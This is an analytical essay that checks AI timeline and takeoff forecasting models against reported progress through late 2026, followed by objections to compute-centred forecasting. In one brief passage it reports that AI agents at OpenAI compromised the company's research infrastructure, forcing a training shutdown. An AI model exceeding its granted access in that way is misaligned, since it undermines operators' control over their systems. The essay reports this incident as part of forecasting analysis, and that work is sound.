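In October 2023 Epoch AI revised two growth rates in the Direct Approach's interactive model. The 80% range for growth in spending rose from 34–91% a year to 146–246%. The range for algorithmic progress rose from 0.21–0.65 orders of magnitude a year to 0.244–0.775.

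The table shows roughly what each change does on its own. The estimates start from 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run in 2023, and use the midpoint of each range. They assume that FLOP per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, and they multiply algorithmic progress by 0.66, Epoch AI's median adjustment for slower progress on transformative work.

| Settings | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to reach 10^32 FLOP |
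|---|---|---|
| Old ranges for both | 4.4× | 10.3 |
| New range for algorithms only | 4.9× | 9.5 |
| New range for spending only | 8.0× | 7.3 |
| New ranges for both | 9.0× | 6.9 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from spending. Epoch AI changed the spending range mainly by switching from the trend for the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant runs, which it considered a sounder basis. This switch made a difference of about three years.

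The published median moved further, from the 2036 that Hadshar got with an earlier version of the interactive model to 2029 in the current one. Epoch AI also changed other things, including how it treats arrivals after 2100, so the growth rates may not account for all seven years.

### Whether AI speeds up its own development

Davidson compared his model with Cotra's method at three compute requirements.

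| Requirement for full automation (FLOP) | Cotra's method, without feedback | Full Takeoff Model, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 2062 | 2050 |

Most of the difference comes from the help that early AI provides. The comparison understates this effect because Davidson's milestone is stricter than Cotra's. The bottom row is uncertain because Davidson lists its difference as eight years, but its dates are 12 years apart.

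The strength of the feedback depends on how early AI starts to help. Davidson finds that if the requirement for full automation stays the same, shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years. So two forecasters who agree about the feedback and the final requirement can still give different dates if they disagree about how hard the first 20% of tasks are to automate.

### Limits on spending

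Cotra let spending on the largest run grow only 3% a year after it reached about $200 billion. Davidson let it keep doubling every three years, up to about 1% of world output. A spending limit usually has a modest effect on the arrival date, like the two years Davidson attributes to spending.

In the Direct Approach, the cap on spending matters little until the required training run is very large. With the new growth rates, a run of 10^32 FLOP would cost about $110 billion, and the median cap is about $165 billion. Epoch AI's formula slows spending gradually as it nears the cap, which delays the run by about two months. A run of 10^36 FLOP would cost about $11 trillion if spending kept growing at the same rate. The cap rules that out, so the developer has to wait about three and a half more years for better chips and algorithms.

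### When the forecaster measured the inputs

Newer data on compute and algorithms move the Full Takeoff Model's date from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The model's age is not really a separate cause of this large shift, because the new data change its growth rates and compute requirement.

A model's age does have one effect of its own, because older and newer models state their compute requirements in terms of different years' algorithms. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, a requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms equals 6 × 10^34 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Comparing Davidson's figure directly with the Direct Approach's therefore exaggerates the difference 16-fold, which is a little over a year of growth at the Direct Approach's rate.

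The same confusion makes some disagreements look smaller than they are. Davidson's low-requirement simulations, centred on 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, give about a 28% chance of full automation by 2030. Epoch AI's essay with the 2045 median, which centres the requirement on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, gives about a 2% chance of transformative AI by then. The two requirements seem to differ tenfold, but they differ about 160-fold when both are stated for the same year's algorithms. A 160-fold difference is still only two or three years of growth, so the essay's economic definition and its allowance for delays probably explain more of the gap between the two probabilities.

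In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported two changes to Kokotajlo's inputs that show how new measurements shift a forecast. He cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and he cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. If horizons start at one hour and grow exponentially, and a working year is 2,000 hours, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 19 months and the lower requirement by another six. Kokotajlo's median moved by only about a year and a half, probably because his curve is steeper than an exponential and so would have reached the original requirement sooner, leaving less time to cut.

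### Why models without feedback have longer tails

In a model that only extends past trends, nothing speeds growth up once spending and algorithms reach their limits. If the model includes feedback, AI that falls short of full automation still raises research output and income, so progress can continue after human spending levels off. Epoch AI warned that models that extrapolate, like its own, can overstate the chance of very late arrival dates.

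Davidson compares models with and without feedback, using the same compute requirements in both. Raising the requirement from 10^33 to 10^39 FLOP delays arrival by 19 years without feedback and 12 years with it. If his figure of eight years for the bottom row is correct, feedback shortens the delay by three years instead of seven.

The published ranges follow the same pattern. The Direct Approach's 90% date is 55 years after its median, compared with 21 years in Davidson's low-requirement simulations, though part of that gap comes from the Direct Approach's wider range of requirements. Feedback also doesn't help if even the early milestones are out of reach. When Davidson drew requirements from Cotra's distribution, which includes some enormous ones, his 90% date was 2100 or later.

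Forecasters who share a model with feedback can still disagree about how late the date might be. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's three forecasters put the 10% date for an Automated Coder between January and June 2027, but their 90% dates were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. One reason is that compute and the research workforce grow more slowly in the model's later years. According to the AI Futures Project, this spreads the remaining probability over more years, so a slightly later median can come with a much later 90% date.

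Judgement also widens the range of dates. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he lowered these figures to 60% and 80% because he thought they were too confident.

### Equal medians from opposite assumptions

GATE and Davidson's low-requirement simulations both put the arrival of human-level AI at about 2034. GATE assumes a compute requirement about 300,000 times higher, but meets it by then because its investor spends $25 trillion in the first year. Davidson's simulations reach the same date because they need less compute and let AI do part of the research.

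Using companies' actual spending in both models would make GATE's date much later but hardly change Davidson's. Faster software progress would make GATE's date earlier, since GATE assumes that efficiency initially grows only 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI warns that GATE's solver becomes unreliable for some inputs, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result holds.

Agreement between methods can be weaker evidence than it looks. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated the Automated Coder's arrival date in three ways, by extrapolating time horizons, coding uplift and AI company revenue. The three dates were almost the same, which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the dates, so he is unlikely to have tuned them deliberately. But he chose all three sets of inputs himself, and the forecasters admit that they may have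 been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### What more data could settle

New data can resolve disagreements about growth rates fairly quickly, because each year adds figures on spending, chips and algorithms. Data can also show how much AI speeds up research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's median dates for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart. By November, after METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

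The returns to software research are harder to measure, because this requires data on both how much research companies do and how much it achieves. Measuring them would be valuable, since doubling this parameter moved the high-requirement date by 11 years. The experiment on human judges that Barnett and Besiroglu proposed would similarly narrow the range of the Direct Approach's compute requirement.

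Forecasters can't directly measure the compute needed for the last few tasks until AI gets close to doing them. They can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a different measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead are unsure whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, but they find the required coding uplift much clearer. Kokotajlo uses 20-fold, while the full model gives 32-fold. If uplift minus one doubles every five months, AI reaches 32-fold only three and a half months after 20-fold.

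Forecasters have to choose whether transformative AI means a capable system or a changed economy, because no measurement can settle it. They also have to decide whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns. Until August 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project differed on this. They now forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible. If governments halted development for a year, such a forecast could still be right, but the same date given as a prediction of when AI will actually arrive would be a year too early.

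## What the models predicted and what has happened

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human-level AI in 2034 or 2043, but the models behind such dates also cover earlier years. There is now a record to compare with their predictions about how well people can spot AI text, how much research AI does and how fast benchmark scores rise.

### Telling AI text from human text

The Direct Approach assumes that a model can do an expert's work if its text is indistinguishable from the expert's. A model would clearly refute this if a careful judge could not tell its text from an expert's over the length of a scientific paper, yet it could not do the expert's work. The best-known tests of 2025 used much shorter texts.

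In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time, then say which was the human. Participants chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers instructed it to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36% of the time without the persona. They chose GPT-4o, also without a persona, 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s.

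This result is little evidence for or against the Direct Approach. Someone who types 40 words a minute produces at most 200 words in five minutes, or about 270 tokens. By the formula in the worked example, a human judge should need 380 tokens to distinguish even Chinchilla, a model from 2022, from a human. The persona also doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its pretraining loss, so the test depends on much more than prediction error. At 73%, the AI was still distinguishable from the human, because a judge who learned that the AI seemed more human could reverse every guess and be right 73% of the time.

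AI writing is easier to recognize in longer texts. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked readers to sort 300 non-fiction articles into human and AI writing. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for writing was wrong about one article.

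That result is some evidence that the slowdown factor is lower than 53, the median in Epoch AI's staff poll. If the articles ran to 1,000 tokens, the panel was 99% confident at the end of each, and the models' text diverged from human text by 0.1 nats per token, then the panel's slowdown factor was at most 22. Using 22 instead of 53 in the worked example would raise the compute requirement roughly 300-fold and delay the date by about two and a half years.

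But the divergence of 0.1 is a guess, and it should be the figure for finished models, which have a recognisable house style that their base models lack. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) had AI write literary excerpts of up to 450 words in the manner of well-known authors. Detection software flagged 97% of the excerpts when the models were given only instructions, and 3% when the researchers had first trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works. A little extra training on style made the text much harder to detect, presumably without making the model better at science.

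So detection tests can mislead in both directions. A model can pass a test of a few hundred words because it has learned a style of writing, which is little evidence of competence, and a model that fails may still do expert work, as the mathematics of 2026 shows. These findings neither contradict nor support the Direct Approach, which claims only that passing at length, against a good judge, is enough to show competence. Checking that claim still requires the test Barnett and Besiroglu proposed in 2023, with papers as the text and a measured slowdown factor in place of a poll.

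### How much AI research AI does

Automation models predict that AI will speed up AI research well before it can do all of the work, and this prediction is easier to check. The three largest American labs have reported very different speedups.

OpenAI has the most detailed figures. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by task. According to Udinmwen, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The 46% also covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and Fortune (2026) reports that they rarely delegate high-level research planning.

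In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Claude models.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help with building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Either the speed-up arrived that autumn or the two statements were based on different standards.

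More AI labour does not mean proportionally more research. OpenAI's agents work 3.1 days for every day a researcher works, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company has not shown a matching rise in scientific output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the researchers also had much more compute, so it is unclear how much the agents contributed. An outside estimate by Epoch AI is evidence of faster engineering, which is only one part of research. Epoch AI had three AI models judge how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure.

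Automation has also caused delays that none of the forecasting models includes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in July, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after its agents compromised its research infrastructure, and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up in labour

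Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic in which METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed Anthropic's employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

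If AI is responsible for most of a doubling in the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' labour by far more than two. Cotra (2026) estimates this multiplier in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both training compute and algorithms, and only the algorithmic part sped up. If algorithms normally supply 55% of progress, as Ho and colleagues' figures suggest, they have to improve (1 + 0.55) / 0.55, or 2.8, times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and compute matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to grow further. Cotra's estimate is roughly tenfold, with much uncertainty, and she notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about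 twelvefold.

Davidson's formula for partial automation can be used to check this. With his ρ of −0.5, a tenfold gain in research labour requires AI to do between 54% and 90% of research tasks. Anthropic's estimate for August was 26%, which by the same formula would raise research labour by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.5. The gap may exist because Claude speeds up work it does not lead, because its share grew considerably between August and October, or because AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR thinks. METR's reasons for crediting AI are mostly redacted, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

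### Whether AI has crossed the 20% threshold

Davidson guessed that by the start of takeoff AI would do 20% to 40% of the cognitive work in AI research and speed up progress 1.3- to 1.8-fold. Anthropic's 26% falls in the first range, and the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report falls in the second. Judged by AI research at one company, the second half of 2026 looks a lot like the start of takeoff as Davidson described it.

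Davidson's threshold covers the whole economy, though, with tasks worth about $10 trillion a year, and the evidence there is much thinner. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about 1% of that. Revenue lags behind ability, so it is a poor measure of how close AI is to the threshold, but OpenAI's own figures also suggest that it is still far away. OpenAI's staff have unlimited access to its best models and know how to use them, yet more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human help. Most firms would do worse. Claude also "led" its 26% under supervision, whereas Davidson counts a task as automated only when AI replaces the person.

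AI has probably crossed the 20% threshold for AI research at Anthropic, by the company's own definition, but probably not for all cognitive work. The difference matters because Davidson's forecast counts its three years from the economy-wide threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, after reading METR's report, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

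### One acceleration or two

Forecasters who extend trends need to know whether the recent pace is a new trend or a temporary burst. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the longest record available. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, although its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Epoch AI also tested the shape of the acceleration. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of capability, and scored each curve on how well it predicted later models that the fit had not used. It found that a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described three of the measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This favours a single step up over progress that keeps accelerating, but several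 steeper curves did almost as well, and the data ended in April 2026.

METR's finding at Anthropic then raised the question of whether a second acceleration had occurred. nostalgebraist argues that it is the first one arriving late. If the industry had doubled its pace in 2024 and again in 2025, the best scores would now be rising four times as fast as they did before 2024, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 speed-up, because the agents of the time were too weak.

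The index offers a rough check. According to Epoch AI, the best score in November 2025 was 154, for Gemini 3 Pro. A year later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which Epoch AI describes as above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra. That gain of 20 points in a year is a third more than the previous 15, whereas a second doubling would have produced 30. The comparison uses only two scores, and Gemini 3 Pro's is uncertain by several points. Still, the result falls between the two positions and agrees with METR's calculation for all developers together, which gave 1.4 times the earlier pace instead of 1.9. METR gave two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's older scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

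The shape of Anthropic's data is also open to dispute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had earlier considered chance, catching up and a jump in compute as explanations for its gains. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a one-off jump at Mythos, a new and larger class of model, and found that the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before it. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that old pace only recently. In its analysis, METR rejects a jump with no change in slope, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

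Two more years of scores from several labs would probably settle this. If Anthropic was only catching up, its pace should slow towards the industry's, and OpenAI and Google should not speed up. If AI is doing the work, every lab with comparable agents should speed up. OpenAI's 2026 models are some evidence that AI is doing the work, and Google DeepMind's October report is some evidence against it.

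A point on the index may also not represent the same amount of progress over time. Its size depends on how Epoch AI's model spaces out difficulty, and people write new benchmarks in response to what the latest AI can do. dprkay suspects that this tends to produce straight lines. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Naam thinks the benchmark trends are misleading. He estimates that a model whose benchmark results imply 80% success on 26.7-hour tasks reaches that rate in OpenAI's own work only on tasks of about 12 minutes, a 133-fold gap. The gap widened between June and October. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks researchers hand over may be impossible. If a fifth of them were, no agent could reach 80% on any length of task, and the measure would show almost no progress however good the agents became.

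### Research mathematics before routine work

The order in which AI has achieved things has surprised people more than the pace. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes. The result implies two other central conjectures of the field. In November they proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The exponent sets how fast the arithmetic needed to multiply large tables of numbers grows with their size, and many researchers had expected it to be 2. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, came the same month. Yet the same company's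 agents failed at three-quarters of the tasks that involved writing code to run its models.

The Direct Approach gives an upper bound on the compute needed, and that bound looks loose. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to perhaps 2 × 10^28 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, about a thousandth of what the worked example requires for text the length of a paper to be indistinguishable from a human's. If systems anywhere near that size produce results that experts had sought for decades, the bound is far too high for mathematics. It may still be about right for sciences where machines can't check the answers. Epoch AI also expected automated science to transform the economy. AI can now do research-level mathematics without that effect, but after only a few weeks it is too soon to expect one.

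These results have little effect on the share of tasks automated in the Full Takeoff Model, because Davidson weights tasks by wages and few people earn their living by proving theorems. Automating all of pure mathematics would raise that share by a tiny fraction of a percentage point. The results matter more as evidence about the effective FLOP gap. AI has surpassed the best specialists in one field while remaining unreliable at ordinary work in another. That supports the reviewer who argued that the gap depends on differences between kinds of task, and it suggests a wider gap than Davidson assumed. If the final requirement is held fixed, a wider gap means a longer takeoff that started sooner.

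The mathematical results can't be placed on METR's time-horizon scale. A conjecture that stayed open for 35 years did not take any one person 35 years of work, and METR bases a task's length on how long it takes the people who complete it. Mathematics also has proof checkers, so success there is weak evidence about work that lacks such a check.

### A verdict on each model

The table compares the main checkable claims with what has happened. "Contradicted" applies only to the specific claim, since a model can be wrong about a growth rate and still give a sensible date.

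| Model | Claim | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year | About 10.7-fold | Contradicted, too slow |
| Direct Approach | Text that passes for an expert's at length implies expert ability | No test at the length of a paper | Not yet testable |
| Direct Approach | 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 | Not arrived | Not yet testable |
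| Full Takeoff Model | AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of it | About 2× faster progress at Anthropic, mostly due to AI | Confirmed at one company |
| Full Takeoff Model | Investors wake up around 2034 | Already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year | Contradicted, too late |
| Full Takeoff Model | About three years from 20% to full automation | Economy-wide 20% probably not reached | Not yet testable |
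| GATE | Optimal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025 | At least 40 times less | Contradicted as a forecast |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons grow in proportion to compute | Horizons grew faster | Contradicted so far |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Under a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | 1.7-fold, derived from METR's estimate | Contradicted, too slow |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated Coder around 2030 | Not arrived | Not yet testable |

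Most of the contradicted claims predicted progress that was too slow. The exception is GATE, whose modelled investor knew how much compute full automation would take and spent accordingly. The Full Takeoff Model did best on structure, because it centred its forecast on feedback from partial automation in early 2023, but worst on the timing of investment. The confirmation of its structure is provisional, since it depends on one company, one benchmark index and evidence that METR could not publish.

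The Automated Coder may be closer than the table suggests. The median survey respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents, which is already partway to preferring the AI to all their programmers.

Several predictions can be checked in 2027. GATE's default run predicts 23% growth in world output that year, which would be unmistakable. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If none exists by the end of the year, that would count against their November update, much as METR's report counted against the previous version. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. If there is one, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, Anthropic's scores should flatten over the same months.

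## Objections to treating compute as the main driver

A forecast can match past progress and still depend on a wrong assumption about its cause. The case for treating compute as the cause, a view that critics and defenders call compute-centrism, rests on five premises.

1. What an AI can do depends on its effective compute.
2. A better algorithm multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale.
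3. Current methods would reach human-level work at an amount of effective compute that developers will be able to afford.
4. Once developers have that compute, AI takes over the work.
5. When compute for experiments runs short, more research effort can make up for it, and the reverse.

Any forecast that turns a compute requirement into a date for widespread automation depends on premises 1 to 4. Premise 5 matters for models in which AI speeds up its own development, because many AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for chips.

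### Premise 1: capability depends on effective compute

Forecasters attribute any gain that compute does not explain to algorithmic progress, but much of it may come from better training data. Beren Millidge calls the term misleading for this reason in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs look too similar to account for such a large gain. Data could explain part of it. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to copy a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took 3% of the compute.

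The source of the gains matters because good data may run out. Patel and Han found that better data had improved efficiency more than better model design. But most of their data sets were selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can improve the data only so much. They also suspect that filtering helps large models less than the small ones they trained, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

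A defender of compute-centrism can answer that effective compute already includes the savings from better data. If better data halves the compute needed for some ability, effective compute doubles, just as it would with a better algorithm. This preserves the premise only through how compute is counted, and it gives a forecaster less reason to extend the past rate of growth, since part of that growth may depend on a finite stock of data. Epoch AI has a stronger reply, which is that developers do best by increasing model size and training text together, so a run with 100 times more compute needs only ten times more text.

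Reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic checks, are harder to reconcile with the premise that compute is the main driver. Developers build them to teach particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet, so two models with equal effective compute can be good at different jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) acknowledges that automating AI research may require environments for most parts of a researcher's work, because skills learned in one environment still transfer poorly to others. The same would apply to other professions, and jobs without environments would be automated last, if at all.

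New methods could also make human-level AI arrive earlier than forecast. Cotra's anchor for a single human lifetime, about 10^24 FLOP, is a hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. This comparison favors people because it leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain, but it suggests that some way of learning needs far less compute than today's methods. If researchers found one, most published estimates of the compute required would be far too high.

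Epoch AI replies that compute probably drives the discovery of better methods too. In chess programs and in software for logic and scheduling problems, algorithms and hardware have contributed about equally to progress. That would be a strange coincidence if better algorithms came from insight alone, but it makes sense if researchers need more compute to test new methods, or if the methods work only on fast machines. Epoch AI calls this conclusion speculative, and the past pattern can't rule out one unusually good idea that breaks it.

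### Premise 2: algorithms multiply compute by a fixed factor

If some methods work only with large amounts of compute, their benefit is not a fixed multiplier. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods. Earlier research had found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale experiments accounted for less than a hundredfold gain, even with estimates added for untested changes.

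Most of the remainder seems to come from two changes whose value grows with compute. At about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of a typical notable model of 2023, replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer gave an estimated 352-fold gain. Dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend gave another 3.7-fold gain. The other changes counted contribute only a further 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,400-fold. The 352-fold figure is extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude, since the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP.

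Davidson uses made-up numbers to show how a forecaster can be misled when an algorithm's savings depend on the scale of the training run. Suppose "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A company that adopts it at 10^20 and compares it with the old design when its runs reach 10^25 will record a fourfold algorithmic gain. If its runs had stayed at 10^20 FLOP, it would have recorded a gain of 10%.

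Treating algorithmic progress as independent of compute growth does little harm while training runs keep growing at the old pace, because the forecaster is extending a trend that already includes the effect of that growth. The error matters once compute growth stalls. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025, but would have doubled only every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Another hundredfold gain from algorithms alone would take 3.9 years at the faster rate and 7.2 years at the slower one. Even at the slower rate, most of the gain came from the invention of the transformer, which can't be repeated.

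A halved rate would also halve r, Davidson's returns parameter for software, from about 1.25 to 0.6. That is well below the 1 needed for self-sustaining progress on fixed hardware.

In November 2026 Davidson argued that the true correction is much smaller, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Suppose the company in the example compares the two designs when its runs have only tripled in size. If the new design's advantage grows steadily with scale, the company records a gain of about 1.24 instead of 4. The new design then becomes the standard of comparison, so any further growth in its advantage counts as a return on compute rather than as algorithmic progress.

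His second example, also invented, is a company that trains with 10^25 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient at the new scale. At the old scale they are only 2.5 times as efficient, which is about 24% less progress on a logarithmic scale. Reducing an r of 1.25 by 24% gives 0.95, just below the 1 needed for self-sustaining progress. More frequent measurement would shrink the correction, so his argument is sound, but whether the effect is "small" depends on how far r is above 1 before the correction. The argument also applies better to companies' private measurements than to public estimates, many of which compare methods from several years apart.

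Scale-dependent algorithms could also make AI arrive sooner. If some methods start to help only at 10^28 FLOP, nobody could have noticed them yet, and researchers might discover several in the next few generations of training runs.

### Premise 3: current methods can reach the requirement

Some critics doubt that any amount of compute would be enough with today's methods. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, asks why companies pay for environments that teach models to use Excel if they are close to building something that learns as people do, since a new employee picks up such skills on the job. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, adds that models may have made little progress in how much they learn from each example, and that companies have mostly given them wider and better data. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, describes 2020 to 2025 as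 an age of scaling and expects an age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025). If today's methods lack a necessary ingredient, projections of chips and spending do little to predict when someone will find it.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 rule out the strongest form of this objection, that models built by current methods could never go beyond what people already know. They are much weaker evidence against Patel's version. Mathematics has a huge supply of practice problems and proof checkers that grade every attempt, so slow learning hinders a model less there than in almost any other field. A job with few written examples and no automatic grading is a harder test.

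Forethought gives the best reply, which is that today's methods only have to become good enough at AI research to find a better way of learning, without mastering every other job themselves. The learning method that mastered chess also mastered Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. A more efficient method developed inside a data centre should likewise work on accounting or nursing records, after perhaps a few months of collecting data.

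The reply assumes that current methods can automate AI research first, and Forethought sees obstacles to this. Models understand transformers well partly because people have written so much about them, but nobody will have written about a design that an AI has just invented. Models also learn a great deal from human experts, and once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce its own training examples.

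Forethought expects these obstacles to slow each step by a similar proportion without stopping the acceleration. If successive generations of AI would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, and so on, a 50% delay makes them take 18, 9 and 4.5, and the whole series takes 36 months instead of 24. This conclusion depends on the percentage delay staying about the same at every step. If each generation were harder to teach than the last, progress might not accelerate at all.

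### Premise 4: automation follows once the compute is there

People may take years to let an AI system do a job it can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will set the pace of that transformation. Narayanan and Kapoor first made this case in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

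Kapoor and colleagues use drug development as one example, because clinical trials take years no matter how fast researchers find new molecules. If a drug takes ten years to develop and three of them are spent on discovery, AI that made discovery instant would still leave seven years of work. Kapoor and colleagues think reform could shorten the trials, but that depends on regulators and hospitals, not on compute.

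Early evidence from business fits their view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected productivity to rise 1.4% over the next three years.

Defenders can reply that slow adoption affects only forecasts of economic change, not forecasts of what AI can do. Adoption is also fastest in AI research, where AI companies are their own customers. But AI companies need revenue to keep buying chips, so if their other customers reorganise slowly, effective compute grows more slowly, which would delay AI capabilities too. Public opposition can also slow the growth of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least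 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues also dispute how capable AI is, citing a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they asked frontier agents to conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is one early test, which they plan to repeat with newer models, but it measures the skill that forecasts of rapid self-improvement most depend on.

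Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI could keep getting better at making training more efficient while improving slowly at everything else. This would require only the narrow capabilities to feed back into research. The gap might not last, since a system searching for higher benchmark scores could discover a way of learning that also helps with open-ended work.

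### Premise 5: research effort and experiments can replace each other

AI research takes both thinking and compute for testing ideas. Economists describe how well one can stand in for the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write total research effort as

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

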